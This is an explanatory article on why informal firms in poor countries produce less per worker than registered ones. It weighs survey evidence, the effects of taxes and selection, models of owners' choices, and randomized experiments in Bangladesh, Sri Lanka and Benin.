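# The productivity gap of informal firms, and what it shows about the cost of operating outside the law

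## Informal firms and the size of the productivity gap

An informal firm is a business that makes lawful goods or services but has not registered with the state. In poor countries, furniture workshops, garages and small restaurants are commonly run this way. *Informality* (Ulyssea, Bobba and colleagues, 2025), a review of the economic research, puts the informal sector at 30 to 70 percent of output and 20 to 80 percent of the labor force in most low- and middle-income countries. Informal firms produce much less per worker than registered firms, about a fifth as much in the best-known comparison. Economists have argued for decades over how much of this gap comes from operating outside the law and how much from the kind of people who do so. Operating outside the law may itself hold a firm back, since its owner may find it hard to borrow from a bank or to sue a customer who does not pay, and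 may keep the business small so that inspectors overlook it. But the people who stay outside the law may also be those who would produce little wherever they worked.

The answer also matters for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions, including transactions, with little supervision. An agent's principal is the person or company it acts for, and whom others can hold responsible for what it does. If firms that break the law lose access to credit, contracts and courts, then an agent that obeys the law might have an advantage over one that breaks it. Whether it does depends partly on how much firms lose by breaking the law, and there is evidence on that.

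An informal firm differs from an illegal business, which sells a forbidden product whether or not it is registered. A registered import company that ships cocaine is an illegal business, while an unregistered bakery is an informal firm that could register and keep selling the same bread.

Among firms with lawful products, Ulyssea and colleagues separate two margins of informality. The extensive margin is whether a firm registers at all. The intensive margin is how far a registered firm breaks the rules, for example by hiring workers off the books. Even the extensive margin is blurred, because a firm can register with one office and hide from another. In *The Unofficial Economy in Africa*, the economists La Porta and Shleifer (2016) describe a furniture maker in Busia, in western Kenya, who had registered with the municipal council but paid no taxes and kept all ten of his workers off the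 books. They count a firm as registered only if it has registered with the central government, which usually means having a tax identification number. By that rule the furniture maker is informal. So are the firms registered only with a local agency, which make up 35 percent of the unregistered firms in one set of their African surveys and 46 percent in the other.

Productivity here means value added per worker, which is sales minus purchased materials and energy, divided by the number of workers. Total factor productivity would be the better measure because it relates output to all inputs, including capital, but few informal owners could say what their tools and stock are worth. The productivity gap is the observed difference between informal and formal firms, whatever its cause. The penalty is the part of the gap caused by operating outside the law. Selection is the part that arises because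 less productive owners are the ones who stay unregistered, so the gap can be very large even if the penalty is close to zero.

A firm with low productivity can still be profitable and last for years. In Egypt's 2008 survey, the average unregistered firm added $1,138 of value per employee, about a sixth of the $7,169 in the average small registered firm. To estimate the owner's profit, La Porta and Shleifer assume that wages take 20 percent of sales, or $296 per employee, and that there are no other costs. That leaves $842 per employee before tax. Part of this is pay for the owner's own hours and a return on the tools. But if the owner's best available job pays less, the business is worth running and will continue. A bed maker whom La Porta met in Madagascar had been in business for seven years. He had fifty beds lined up along the street, sold two or three a week, and built another whenever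 he sold one.

There are three competing explanations of the gap. Hernando de Soto, a Peruvian economist, argued that informal owners are capable entrepreneurs held back by costly registration, heavy regulation and insecure property rights, so legal reform would set off growth. Santiago Levy, writing on Mexico, and Diana Farrell of the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm, stressed what informal firms gain by avoiding taxes and rules. Farrell added that the savings let them take customers from better firms that comply. *Informality and Development* (La Porta and Shleifer, 2014) defends a third explanation, the dual view, which holds that most informal firms are too unproductive to bear the costs of registering and would gain little from it. La Porta and Shleifer's original 2008 study, *The Unofficial Economy and Economic Development*, had labeled the first two views "romantic"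 and "parasite". Since they argue for one of the three views and also produced the most quoted numbers in the dispute, there is reason to look closely at how they built the comparison.

### What the World Bank surveys found

The data come from three World Bank questionnaires. For the Enterprise Survey, contractors took lists of registered firms, mostly from government statistical offices, telephoned a sample, and dropped any firm with fewer than five employees. For the Informal Survey and the Micro Survey, they went door to door in neighborhoods with many informal or very small businesses. These two surveys included some registered firms as well as unregistered ones. La Porta and Shleifer compared the unregistered firms in each country with that country's Enterprise Survey firms. The 2014 paper extends the comparison to surveys as late as 2010, so its newest figures are about sixteen years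 old.

La Porta and Shleifer report that informal firms add, on average across 27 surveys, 20 percent as much value per worker as formal firms. The figure ranges from 1 percent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to 70 percent in Cape Verde. It is below 20 percent in 20 of the surveys, and the median is 15 percent. Two surveys of Cape Verde and one of Afghanistan raise the average.

The firms also differ in size. The average informal firm in these data employs 4 people, and the average formal firm employs 126. The formal figure overstates the average for all registered firms, because the Enterprise Survey leaves out those with fewer than five employees.

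Informal firms might be less productive only because they are small. La Porta and Shleifer therefore also compare them with small formal firms, and the median informal firm still reaches just 21 percent of the productivity of small formal firms. The two groups are at best roughly similar in size, though La Porta and Shleifer describe them as the same size. "Small" means fewer than twenty employees, and in the 2008 study the small registered firms averaged about ten workers and the unregistered firms about four. The gap also varies a good deal by country, and in Cameroon and one of the two Cape Verde surveys informal firms match or slightly exceed small formal firms.

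In the African data, small registered firms produce about 3.3 times as much value per worker as the unregistered firms in the Informal Survey, and about 2.2 times as much as those in the Micro Survey. (La Porta and Shleifer report these gaps as 120 and 80 percent, but their figures are differences in logarithms, which understate gaps this large when read as percentages.) In seven of the eighteen country comparisons, the difference is too imprecise to be statistically significant. I think the comparison within the street surveys is more informative.

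In the Micro Survey, value added per worker in unregistered firms is about 61 percent of that in registered firms that interviewers found in the same districts. In the Informal Survey, the gap is even smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

La Porta and Shleifer also run a regression that holds a firm's total sales constant, and in it unregistered firms are more productive than registered ones, by about 33 percent in the Informal Survey and 44 percent in the Micro Survey. This does not show that size explains the gap, because total sales are sales per worker multiplied by the number of workers, so holding them constant removes much of the productivity difference being studied. They also warn that size and productivity are outcomes of the same forces.

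The evidence that informal firms grow more slowly than formal ones is weaker than the usual summary suggests. La Porta and Shleifer give employment growth of 5 percent a year for informal firms and 10 percent for formal ones, but that contrast comes from the Informal Survey alone. La Porta and Shleifer had reported in 2008 that unregistered firms in the Micro Survey grew faster than the Enterprise Survey firms, at 24.3 against 17.6 percent. In the African Informal Surveys up to 2009, the averages are almost equal, at 7.4 and 7.8 percent. Averages are a poor guide here, since a workshop that goes from two workers to three has grown by half. The median unregistered firm in both African samples did not grow, while the median registered firm grew by 2.1 percent in one comparison and 11.8 percent in the other. The typical informal firm can therefore fairly be described as stagnant, though a minority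 do expand.

The average informal firm had been in business for 9.9 years in the Informal Survey of the 2008 study and 7.0 years in the Micro Survey. These averages leave out firms that had already closed, so they are a poor guide to a new firm's chances of survival. They do show that many businesses can stay open for a long time while unregistered, small and unproductive.

### Very small firms in Colombia

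The Enterprise Survey leaves out the smallest registered firms, so a comparison among very small businesses is a useful check. *Informal versus Formal* (Gutiérrez and Rodríguez-Lesmes, 2022) uses a Colombian government survey that followed tens of thousands of shops, workshops and service businesses from 2012 to 2016, all with up to nine workers. Formal firms sold about twice as much per worker as informal ones. The ratio was nearly the same for people working alone and for firms with two or more workers.

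The informal firms are therefore at about half the formal level, far above the 20 percent in the World Bank comparison. The two comparisons differ in more than firm size. Colombia is richer than most of the World Bank's countries. The definition of formality is broad, since a firm needs only a tax registration, a business registration or accounting records to qualify. The survey also measures sales without subtracting costs, and about three-fifths of the firms are in trade, where a shop can have high sales but add little value. Gutiérrez and Rodríguez-Lesmes also found that the two groups overlap widely, with both formal and informal firms at most levels of sales per worker.

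The gap between formal and informal firms is a bad estimate of how much productivity a firm loses by being informal. In the same data, formal firms had twice the sales per worker of informal firms, but when Gutiérrez and Rodríguez-Lesmes followed individual firms into and out of formality, sales per worker were only about a fifth higher in the formal years.

| Informal firms compared with | Informal level as a share of the formal level | Source |
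|---|---|---|
| Registered firms with five or more workers, 27 surveys | 20% on average, median 15% | La Porta and Shleifer, 2014 |
| Registered firms with fewer than 20 workers, 23 surveys | median 21% | La Porta and Shleifer, 2014 |
| Registered firms with fewer than 20 workers, Africa | about 30% (Informal Survey) and 45% (Micro Survey) | La Porta and Shleifer, 2016 |
| Registered firms in the same Micro Survey, Africa | about 61% | La Porta and Shleifer, 2016 |
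| Registered firms with up to nine workers, Colombia | about 50%, in sales per worker | Gutiérrez and Rodríguez-Lesmes |

The rows cover different countries and years, but the productivity gap is smaller when the registered firms are more similar to the informal ones in size and location.

### Problems of measurement

An owner who hides sales from the tax office may also hide them from an interviewer. La Porta and Shleifer cite work by de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff, who found that very small firms understate their profits to researchers by about 30 percent, mostly through poor recall. If informal firms understated value added by the same proportion and registered firms reported correctly, informal productivity that was truly 29 percent of the registered level would appear as 20 percent. Misreporting could explain the whole gap only if informal owners concealed four-fifths of their value added.

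La Porta and Shleifer offer two checks on whether informal firms underreport their sales. If owners understated only sales, their spending on inputs would look too large relative to sales. It does not in the 2008 data, where unregistered firms in the Informal Survey spent 30.5 percent of sales on raw materials and small registered firms spent 43.2 percent. The later African data are less clear. Unregistered firms spent 9.4 percent of sales on energy and small registered firms spent 4.6 percent, which is what underreporting would produce. The second check compares wages. Equally productive firms should pay about the same, but informal firms pay roughly half as much as small formal firms. La Porta and Shleifer concede that neither check would detect an owner who understates every number in proportion. They doubt that many do, because respondents took part voluntarily and spoke freely about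 tax evasion and bribes among "firms like theirs", which people afraid of exposure would be unlikely to do.

The lack of data on capital is more serious. The street surveys did not record the value of a firm's equipment, because owners seldom have the records. Indirect evidence suggests a large difference. In the 2008 study, 5.5 percent of unregistered firms owned a generator, compared with 20.1 percent of small registered firms and 77 percent of big ones. As a substitute for capital, La Porta and Shleifer use spending per worker on materials, energy and machines. Among African firms, with national income and industry held constant, the productivity of unregistered firms is 23 to 28 percent of the Enterprise Survey level. When spending on those inputs is also held constant, it is about 48 percent. A good part of the gap is therefore associated with how much each worker has to work with. The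 regression cannot show why informal workers have so little. An owner may lack machines because no bank will lend to an unregistered firm, which would be a penalty for not registering, or because the owner would not know how to use them profitably.

The surveys exclude street sellers, the largest and poorest group of the self-employed, and including them would widen the gap. About 85 percent of the firms in the street surveys of the 2008 study had at least two employees besides the owner. The surveys also leave out registered firms with fewer than five workers, and including those on the formal side would probably narrow the gap. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

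Value added is measured in money, so it reflects prices as well as quantities. La Porta and Shleifer saw rough furniture with visible nails in informal workshops, and poor customers pay little for such goods. An informal worker who makes as many chairs as one in a registered factory will have lower measured productivity if each chair sells for less.

### The gap that taxes create by themselves

Part of the gap requires no difference in skill, tools or customers. Suppose that a firm with L workers produces output

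Y = A·L^α,

where A stands for the quality of the owner and the technology, and α, a number between 0 and 1, governs how quickly extra workers become less useful. Let the price of output be 1 and leave out materials, so that output equals value added. All firms hire at the same wage w.

An owner who pays no tax hires until the last worker adds exactly what that worker costs:

α·A·L^(α−1) = w.

Output per worker is A·L^(α−1), which therefore equals w/α. Now take an owner who pays a payroll tax t on wages and a tax s on revenue. This owner keeps only 1−s of each unit sold and pays w(1+t) for each worker, and so stops hiring earlier, at the point where

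(1−s)·α·A·L^(α−1) = w(1+t).

Output per worker in the taxed firm is then w(1+t)/(α(1−s)). Dividing the untaxed figure by the taxed one gives

(1−s)/(1+t).

With a payroll tax of 30 percent and a revenue tax of 20 percent, the untaxed firm's output per worker is 0.8/1.3, or 62 percent, of the taxed firm's, even though both have the same technology. Because its labor is cheaper, the untaxed firm hires workers whom the taxed firm would turn away, and each additional worker lowers its average output per worker.

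By the definitions above, this difference is part of the penalty because staying outside the tax system causes it, but the owner loses nothing by it. If α = 0.6 and A is the same for both firms, the taxed owner ends up with about 39 percent of the profit of the untaxed owner, whose firm is less productive. Low value added per worker can therefore reflect a tax saving as well as a handicap.

The tax wedge is too small to explain the survey results on its own. It predicts that informal firms would be 62 percent as productive as formal ones, but the surveys average 20 percent, so allowing for the wedge still leaves informal firms at about a third of the formal level. The tax rates in the example are also on the high side. For Egypt, La Porta and Shleifer use a payroll tax of 25.6 percent and a value-added tax of 10 percent. Treating the value-added tax as a tax on revenue, the formula gives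 72 percent, while the survey figure is 16. Registered firms evade taxes as well. A firm that paid only half of the example's 30 and 20 percent would face rates of 15 and 10, and the ratio would rise to 78 percent. The model also gets firm size wrong. With equal A and α = 0.6, the taxed firm should employ about 30 percent as many people as the untaxed one, but the registered firms in the surveys employ some thirty times as many as the informal ones, so something other than tax must make them large.

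The assumption of equal wages is also doubtful. If informal firms pay half of what small formal firms pay, the ratio in the example falls from 62 to 31 percent, which is not far above the 21 percent median for that comparison. But the lower wage would then need explaining. La Porta and Shleifer found that employees of unregistered and registered firms had nearly the same education, so less schooling, the obvious explanation, is unlikely to explain it.

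## Why less productive firms stay unregistered

Taxes affect a firm's measured productivity, and they also affect which owners choose to pay them. Registration costs about the same whatever the owner's ability, but capable owners gain more from it because it allows them to run a larger business. They are therefore more likely to register, and according to the selection argument, this alone could produce much of the productivity gap. De Soto, Levy and Farrell, and La Porta and Shleifer disagree about which owners stay unregistered and why, so they also disagree about what cheaper registration and stricter enforcement would do.

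### What the competing explanations predict

The best argument for de Soto's view is that an owner's current output is poor evidence of what that owner could produce. Owners must pay for registration before they earn anything from it, and someone who cannot borrow may never raise the money, however profitable the larger business would be. Without secure title to the workshop, the same owner has nothing to pledge for a loan and good reason not to install machines. In a survey, this firm would look as unproductive as its neighbors. If many informal firms are like this, cheaper registration should lead them to register and grow, while stricter enforcement without a cut in the cost of registration would close firms that could have thrived.

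Levy and Farrell focus on owners who could afford to register but prefer not to. In interviews reported by La Porta and Shleifer, informal owners said that firms like theirs evade about 75 percent of their taxes. Cheaper registration should matter little to such owners, because they stay unregistered to avoid taxes, not the fee. Enforcement should work well, since evaders would either register or lose workers and customers to more efficient firms. La Porta and Shleifer write that informal firms pose little threat to formal ones, but their own tables partly support Farrell. Among registered firms, 12.9 percent named informal competitors as their greatest obstacle, nearly twice the share that named tax rates, and only access to finance was named more often.

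On the dual view, most informal owners lack the skills and the customers for a larger business. A modern workshop has fixed costs that only large sales can cover, and an owner whose neighbors can afford only rough furniture will never sell enough. Among informal firms, 2 percent sell to large firms, compared with 14 percent of the firms in the Enterprise Survey. La Porta and Shleifer also visited owners who complained that they had no money for tools but had several months of slow-selling stock, which they didn't realize was capital. If most informal owners are like this, neither lower fees nor strict enforcement will produce many registrations. A lower fee does not help a firm that could not pay the taxes, and strict enforcement closes the firm and takes away the owner's living.

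Owners' own answers count somewhat against de Soto. When asked for their greatest obstacle, 43.8 percent of informal owners named finance and only 6.3 percent named licenses and permits. But owners who have never tried to register have had little experience with licensing, and their trouble with finance may itself come from being unregistered. Policy results suggest that owners stay unregistered for different reasons. In the studies that Ulyssea and colleagues review, making registration cheaper usually brought in few firms on its own, while inspections and lower taxes brought in more.

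### Ulyssea's model of the choice

*Firms, Informality, and Development* (Ulyssea, 2018) puts all these owners into one model and estimates how many of each kind there are in Brazil. An earlier version, *Firms, Informality and Welfare* (Ulyssea, 2013), sets out the steps.

Owners differ in productivity, θ, which corresponds to A in the earlier formula for output. A firm with L workers produces θ·q(L), where q rises with L but more and more slowly. An unregistered owner pays no tax but risks detection. The model treats the expected fines and bribes as a markup on the wage bill, h(L), which grows faster and faster as the firm gets bigger. The unregistered owner's profit is

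θ·q(L) − h(L)·w·L.

A registered owner pays the revenue tax s and has labor costs of C(L), so the profit is

(1−s)·θ·q(L) − C(L).

C(L) is less than the wage bill plus payroll tax because a registered firm can also hire off the books, at a risk that rises with the number of workers it hides. It does so until another hidden worker would cost more than a legal one. Suppose, for illustration, that hiding L workers multiplies their wage bill by 1 + L²/160, and that the payroll tax is 30 percent. The fourth hidden worker then adds 1.23 wages to costs and the fifth adds 1.38, while a legal worker always adds 1.30. A registered firm therefore hires four people off the books and everyone else with a contract. An unregistered firm cannot hire legally, so its tenth worker adds 2.7 wages.

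An owner with low productivity (θ) wants few workers, and hiding them costs less than paying tax. An owner with a higher θ wants more workers. The cost of hiding them rises at an increasing rate, while taxes rise only in proportion to sales and wages, so above some level of θ the owner earns more by registering.

In the model, an owner must decide whether to register before opening, with only a rough signal of θ. Every owner pays to enter, and registration adds to that cost. Owners whose signal is above a threshold register because they expect enough extra profit to cover the added cost. Others open without registering or do not open at all. Because the signal is imperfect, some informal owners turn out to be more productive than some registered ones.

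Brazilian data on new firms fit this account. Ulyssea compared firms no more than twelve months old and found that the registered ones already had higher value added per worker, although the two groups overlapped substantially. A gap this early cannot result from years of exclusion from banks and courts, but it could result from a disadvantage present from the first day, for instance if unregistered owners have to open with fewer tools.

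### A gap without any penalty

A small example shows how large a gap selection alone can create. Five owners have value added per worker of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 5 and 7, whether or not they register. The wage is 1. An informal firm has 4 workers and pays no tax. A formal firm has 40 workers, pays 20 percent of its value added in tax, and has a fixed cost of 10. An owner with value added per worker of v therefore earns 4(v − 1) informally and 40(0.8v − 1) − 10 formally.

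| Value added per worker | Profit if informal | Profit if formal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.4 | −14.8 | informal |
| 1.3 | 1.2 | −8.4 | informal |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | −2.0 | informal |
| 5 | 16 | 110 | formal |
| 7 | 24 | 174 | formal |

The two profits are equal at v = 1.64, and only the last two owners are above that. Informal firms average 1.3 and formal firms average 6, so the informal average is about 22 percent of the formal average. That is close to the 20 percent average in the World Bank surveys, even though registration doesn't change anyone's productivity and the penalty is zero.

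The numbers were chosen to give this result, so they show only that selection could produce the whole gap. Now suppose registering raises an owner's value added per worker by a fifth, perhaps because a registered firm can borrow. The owner at 1.5 would now reach 1.8 in a formal firm, earn 7.6 instead of 2, and register. The two remaining informal firms average 1.2, the three formal ones average 5.4, and the ratio is again 22 percent. The same gap can therefore appear whether registration does nothing for productivity or raises it by 20 percent. Ulyssea and colleagues describe this as the central difficulty in estimating how formality affects a firm, since better owners are expected to register.

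The original example also illustrates the dispute over policy. If inspectors made informal business impossible, all three informal owners would close, as the dual view predicts, because they would lose money as formal firms. If the government instead abolished the fixed cost of 10, the owners with productivity of 1.3 and 1.5 would register, as de Soto predicts. An owner at 1.6 could survive registration, earning 1.2, but would earn 2.4 informally. Levy and Farrell have this kind of owner in mind. Which explanation is right therefore depends on how many owners are at each level of productivity and on how high taxes and fees are.

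### How many informal firms each explanation fits

Ulyssea estimated those quantities using 2003 Brazilian data from a survey of registered and unregistered small businesses, designed to represent firms with up to five employees, and from the labor ministry's records of all formal firms. Ulyssea tried different values for the unknown costs and the spread of productivity until the simulated economy resembled the real one in chosen statistics. Ulyssea then removed the cost of entering the formal sector from the model and sorted the informal firms by how they would respond.

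| Informal firms in Brazil | 2013 version | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|
| Would register and do well if entry cost nothing | 12.3% | 9.3% |
| Could survive as formal firms but gain more from evasion | 47.8% | 41.9% |
| Too unproductive to survive as formal firms | 39.9% | 48.8% |

By these estimates, de Soto's explanation fits fewer than one in ten informal firms. Levy and Farrell's fits more than four times as many, and La Porta and Shleifer's fits somewhat more than that.

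The largest group was the evaders in the 2013 version and the firms too unproductive to survive in the 2018 version, so the shares are best read as rough estimates. Only the finding that de Soto's explanation fits a small share of firms held in both versions.

The model treats labor as the only input, so it cannot represent an owner who would be productive with a loan and a better saw. Such an owner has low value added in the data, so the estimate of their ability will tend to be too low. Some of the firms in the bottom row may therefore be poor because they lack capital, and they may lack capital because they are informal. The estimates are good evidence that entry fees hold back few firms, but much weaker evidence that nothing else about informality holds firms back.

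Whether a firm is "too unproductive to survive" depends partly on Brazil's taxes and labor rules. With a lower tax, some of these owners could run formal firms. The shares count firms, most of them tiny, so they do not measure each group's share of output or employment.

The model also shows that the apparent effect of registering depends on why firms register. In Ulyssea's simulations, firms that registered because cheaper registration or lower payroll taxes made it more profitable appeared to gain a great deal, while firms that registered because stricter enforcement made it more expensive to stay unregistered appeared to lose a great deal. A study that finds gains from registration has therefore measured the effect of registering together with the effect of whatever led the firms to register.

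### How often informal firms register later

If ability determines who registers, and owners know their ability from the start, few firms should change status. La Porta and Shleifer found that, on average across countries, 91 percent of registered firms had been registered when they started. They conclude that informal firms almost never become formal. If they are right, few informal firms are likely to grow into large companies.

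*Learning in the Shadows* (Guo and Lagos Mondragon, 2025) used national household surveys from Brazil and counted a business as informal if it lacked a tax registration. By that definition, 74 percent of all business owners and 37 percent of those in the top tenth by income were informal. Over one period (a year in the paper's model), 10.1 percent of informal owners became formal. The rate was 5.7 percent for the bottom 40 percent and 27 percent for the top tenth.

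The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different businesses. About nine in ten of the Brazilian informal businesses have no employees, while the World Bank's 91 percent comes from its Enterprise Survey, which leaves out the smallest registered firms. A plumber who works alone and gets a tax number is counted in the Brazilian figure but not in the World Bank's.

The Brazilian rate may also overstate how many owners register and stay registered. About 74 of every 100 business owners are informal, and a tenth of these, or seven to eight, would register each year. About 26 are formal, and three or four of those would leave at the 13 percent exit rate that Guo and Lagos Mondragon report. The formal share would then rise by about four percentage points a year, which could not go on for long. Either many registered owners let their registration lapse or some people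 answer the question differently from one interview to the next. The Colombian firms that Gutiérrez and Rodríguez-Lesmes followed did move in both directions.

Even so, a simple threshold does not easily explain why 37 percent of owners at the top are informal. Guo and Lagos Mondragon report that these high-income informal owners resemble their formal counterparts in education, productivity and profit. With personal and business characteristics held constant, formal owners as a whole earned about 40 percent more than informal ones, but only about 4 percent more within the top tenth. The smaller gap is less striking than it looks because owners' income is largely profit, so selecting those with high incomes guarantees that their profits will be similar. The similarity in education is stronger evidence, since most owners finish school before they open a business.

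Guo and Lagos Mondragon explain these owners' choice with a model in which nobody knows how good a business idea is until they have tried it. Each year's result is the sum of the business's fixed quality, which the owner cannot observe, and that year's luck. After each year the owner moves their estimate of the quality toward the latest result, but by less as they gain experience. When the model is fitted to Brazil, the latest result gets 78 percent of the weight in the new estimate after the first year, 44 percent after the second and 30 percent after the third. Opening informally is a cheap way to test the idea, because the owner can put off paying the entry cost of about 4,900 reais (roughly $1,000) until there is some sign that the business will repay it.

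To check whether the model needed uncertainty, they refitted it with owners who know their quality from the start. In that version, only 1 percent of informal owners registered in a year, and 6 percent of those in the top tenth. It also needed an entry cost 34 times as high to produce the right number of formal owners. These results are a strong argument for including learning in the model. But with learning, owners in the model register after 3.6 years on average, compared with 7 in the data, so something else must also delay them. Slow saving is one candidate, since informal owners in the model can use only as much capital as they own.

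Learning changes the selection argument but does not overturn it. Suppose the owner with a productivity of 5 in the example starts out informally. The four informal firms then average 2.2 and the one formal firm 7, a ratio of 32 percent. When this owner registers, the informal average falls to 1.3, the formal average falls to 6, and the ratio drops to 22 percent. The gap widens because the most productive informal firm has left the group, and again no firm's productivity has changed. *A Framework to Study Agglomeration Informality and Firm Dynamics*, a discussion paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, describes a similar sorting over time, in which the least productive firms close and informal firms register once they become productive enough.

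Guo and Lagos Mondragon also agree with Ulyssea that the entry fee matters little. In their model, halving it lowers the informal share of owners only from 73.6 to 70.3 percent. Adding a 20-point payroll tax cut for young formal firms lowers the share to 60 percent. Closer monitoring reduces it further, but some capable people then never start a business because they can no longer try one out cheaply by running it informally.

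### The education of owners

The best evidence for selection is managers' education, which informality cannot have caused. La Porta and Shleifer report that 7 percent of informal firms have a manager with a college degree, compared with 76 percent of formal firms. This difference does not extend to the firms' workers.

The 76 percent figure is probably too high. The country figures that La Porta and Shleifer plot for formal firms average 68 percent, and three of the sixteen are exactly 100 percent, which is hard to believe. The difference also varies widely between countries, with 34 percent against 19 in Uganda and 89 against 0 in India. Firm size explains part of the difference, because a company with 126 employees can hire a professional manager, while the owner of a four-person workshop runs it personally.

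Education matters less among small firms. *Entrepreneurial Human Capital and Firm Informality* (Abdrazakova, Franjo and Turino, 2025) examines the 2003 survey of small Brazilian businesses, in which 80 percent of owners without a degree ran informal firms. Owners with a degree were more likely to register, but about 56 percent of them still ran informal firms.

The effect of a manager's education on output is less certain. La Porta and Shleifer cite research on formal firms, which they carried out with Gennaioli and Lopez-de-Silanes, that associates each extra year of a manager's schooling with a return of nearly 30 percent, compared with the usual 6 or 7 percent for workers. Schooling alone may not account for that return, because able people stay in school longer and successful companies can attract educated managers. If it did, four years of college would multiply output by almost three,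 which is enough to explain most of the gap. Within countries, regions where average schooling is one year higher also have about a third more registered establishments per person, each with about 13 percent more employees, but prosperous regions also attract educated people.

Abdrazakova and colleagues model how education could lead firms to register. In their model, college makes people better managers, so their firms start larger and grow faster. The tax office can find larger firms more easily, so they gain less from evasion. College also raises what people can earn as employees. Graduates with little talent for business take jobs instead of starting small informal firms, and many talented ones work for a salary until they can open a formal firm directly. When Abdrazakova and colleagues raised Brazil's college attainment to the American level in the model, the informal sector shrank by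 about 31 percentage points and official GDP rose by 42.6 percent. Some of that rise would be existing production newly counted in the statistics. They attribute about 40 percent of the size of Brazil's informal economy to owners' lack of education.

Abdrazakova and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on the model. In 1996 Brazil made it easier to open for-profit colleges, and college entry then rose much more in some areas than in others. The researchers compared age groups with more and less exposure to the reform across these areas. People in areas with larger increases were significantly less likely to run an informal business. This is better evidence than a comparison of graduates with non-graduates, because the reform changed who could go to college. But colleges may have opened where good jobs were already on the way. Some of the people affected may also have become employees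 instead of registering a firm, so the result shows that education changes who runs informal businesses but does not show how productive the same business would be if it registered.

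## What registration does to a firm's sales and profits

Economists have tested how registration affects a business by choosing informal firms at random and helping, paying or pressing them to register. In most of these experiments, the typical firm that registered did not earn noticeably more afterward. The main exception is an experiment in Malawi, where profits rose among firms that received both help with registration and an invitation to a bank's information session.

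### What random assignment measures

PEDL, a research program on private firms in low-income countries, describes the ideal experiment as making some informal firms formal at random and leaving an otherwise identical group informal. Capable owners would be about equally common in both groups, so if the newly formal firms then earned more, registration would be the cause.

In practice researchers cannot register a firm whose owner refuses. They randomize an offer instead, such as free help with the forms, and then adjust for the owners who turn it down:

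effect of registering = (average profit with the offer − average profit without it) / (share registered with the offer − share registered without it).

Suppose that firms with the offer earn $102 a month on average and firms without it earn $100. Suppose also that 30 percent of the firms with the offer register, compared with 10 percent of the others. The offer has then led 20 firms in every 100 to register. If it did not affect the earnings of the other 80, those 20 account for the whole average difference of $2, so they gained an average of $10 a month each.

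This $10 is an average for owners who register because of the offer. It leaves out owners who refuse even with help and those who would have registered anyway, who may expect the largest benefits. The calculation also assumes that the offer affects profits only by getting firms to register. An owner who receives cash for registering may spend it on stock, and the estimated effect of registration would then include whatever the stock earns.

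### Information and threats in Bangladesh

An experiment can measure how registration affects profits only if its offer persuades enough owners to register, and many offers do not. De Giorgi and Rahman (2013), in *SME Registration*, gave Bangladeshi firms step-by-step information on how to register and what they might gain. This made owners more aware of the procedures but did not increase registration.

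Threatening firms with fines worked slightly better. *Small Firms' Formalization* (De Giorgi, Ploenzke and Rahman, 2015) describes an experiment run with the national tax authority on 2,700 unregistered firms in Dhaka. Envoys tried to deliver an official letter to 817 of the firms and succeeded with 583. The letter gave the owner 30 days to get a tax number, which was free and available online, and warned of fines after that. Up to three months later, 17 percent of the firms assigned to the letter said they were registered, compared with 13 percent of the control group. Only 3.1 percent of the firms assigned to the letter and 0.9 percent of the control group could show a valid tax card.

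Only firms with larger revenues responded, which fits the selection argument. Most owners ignored the letter. De Giorgi and colleagues could not tell whether these owners doubted the threat or whether their firms would have made a loss if registered.

### Paying firms to register in Sri Lanka

In *The demand for, and consequences of, formalization among informal firms*, De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2012) got more firms to register by paying them. They surveyed 520 unregistered firms in Colombo and Kandy that had between one and fourteen paid workers. The median firm had three paid workers and earned 25,000 rupees a month, about $220. To register, a firm needed a certificate from a local government office, for a fee of at most about 1,000 rupees. Most banks required the certificate for a loan, but it also made the firm more visible to the tax office.

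The researchers divided the firms at random into a control group and four groups of about a hundred. They gave the four groups a brochure about registration, then offered one group a refund of the fee and the other three 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 rupees for registering.

Only one of the 104 firms in the refund group registered, compared with about a fifth of firms offered 10,000 or 20,000 rupees and 48 percent of those offered 40,000. The 40,000-rupee offer was closer to one and a half months' profit for the median firm than to the two months De Mel and colleagues report.

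The researchers went back to the 29 owners who had not taken the 40,000 rupees. Fourteen had started to register and then learned that they needed permission from whoever owned the land they worked on, often the government or a temple. This is the kind of insecure property right that de Soto had in mind. The experiment cannot show what these firms would gain from registering, because they could not register. Nine other owners thought the payment was too small to make registration worthwhile, and only two of them accepted when the researchers doubled it.

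De Mel and colleagues surveyed the firms again about 15, 22 and 31 months after the offers. Their main estimate is that registering raised monthly profit by 13,706 rupees, or 45 percent of the control group's average. The estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level, and it may include the return on the payment firms received for registering. One fish seller, for instance, used his 40,000 rupees to buy a freezer. When the researchers held each firm's capital constant, the gain fell to 29 percent and was no longer significant. They treat 45 percent as an upper bound and 29 percent as a lower bound, since the lower figure also leaves out any gain from capital that registering helped a firm acquire.

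Most firms gained little or nothing. The distribution of profits was almost the same in the paid groups and the control group except at the very top, where a few firms had grown fast. The researchers visited some of them to check that the growth was real. Two repair shops had become official distributors for a parts manufacturer and no longer had to buy parts through another dealer. A sawmill could now put a forest service stamp on its receipts, which let customers carry wood across municipal boundaries without further permits. Its owner thought he had been losing a quarter of his sales to mills with the stamp.

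Staying unregistered had been costing these owners money. But only 59 firms in the three paid groups registered while the original offers were open, so a few successful firms can change the average a lot, and some of those firms might have grown anyway. Registered firms used receipt books more and advertised more, but they were no more likely to borrow, open a business bank account or sell to the government.

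### Registration with training and tax help in Benin

In 2014 Benin introduced the *entreprenant* status, a legal form for small businesses that was free and took one working day to obtain. *Can Enhancing the Benefits of Formalization Induce Informal Firms to Become Formal?* (Benhassine, McKenzie and colleagues, 2016) used the launch to test three packages of help on 3,596 informal firms in Cotonou, the country's largest city. The average firm had about one employee and earned $79 a month.

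Advisers visited 301 firms to explain the new status and help with the paperwork. They offered another 899 firms the same help, plus business training and support in opening a bank account. They offered a further 1,199 firms all of this and help in disputes with the tax office. The remaining 1,197 were the control group.

In the control group, 2.3 percent of firms registered within two years. The visits alone raised the rate by 9.6 percentage points, the package with training and banking by 13 points, and the full package by 16.3. Personal contact seems to have mattered, because registration did not rise when surveyors later gave half of the control group the program's leaflets with only a short explanation.

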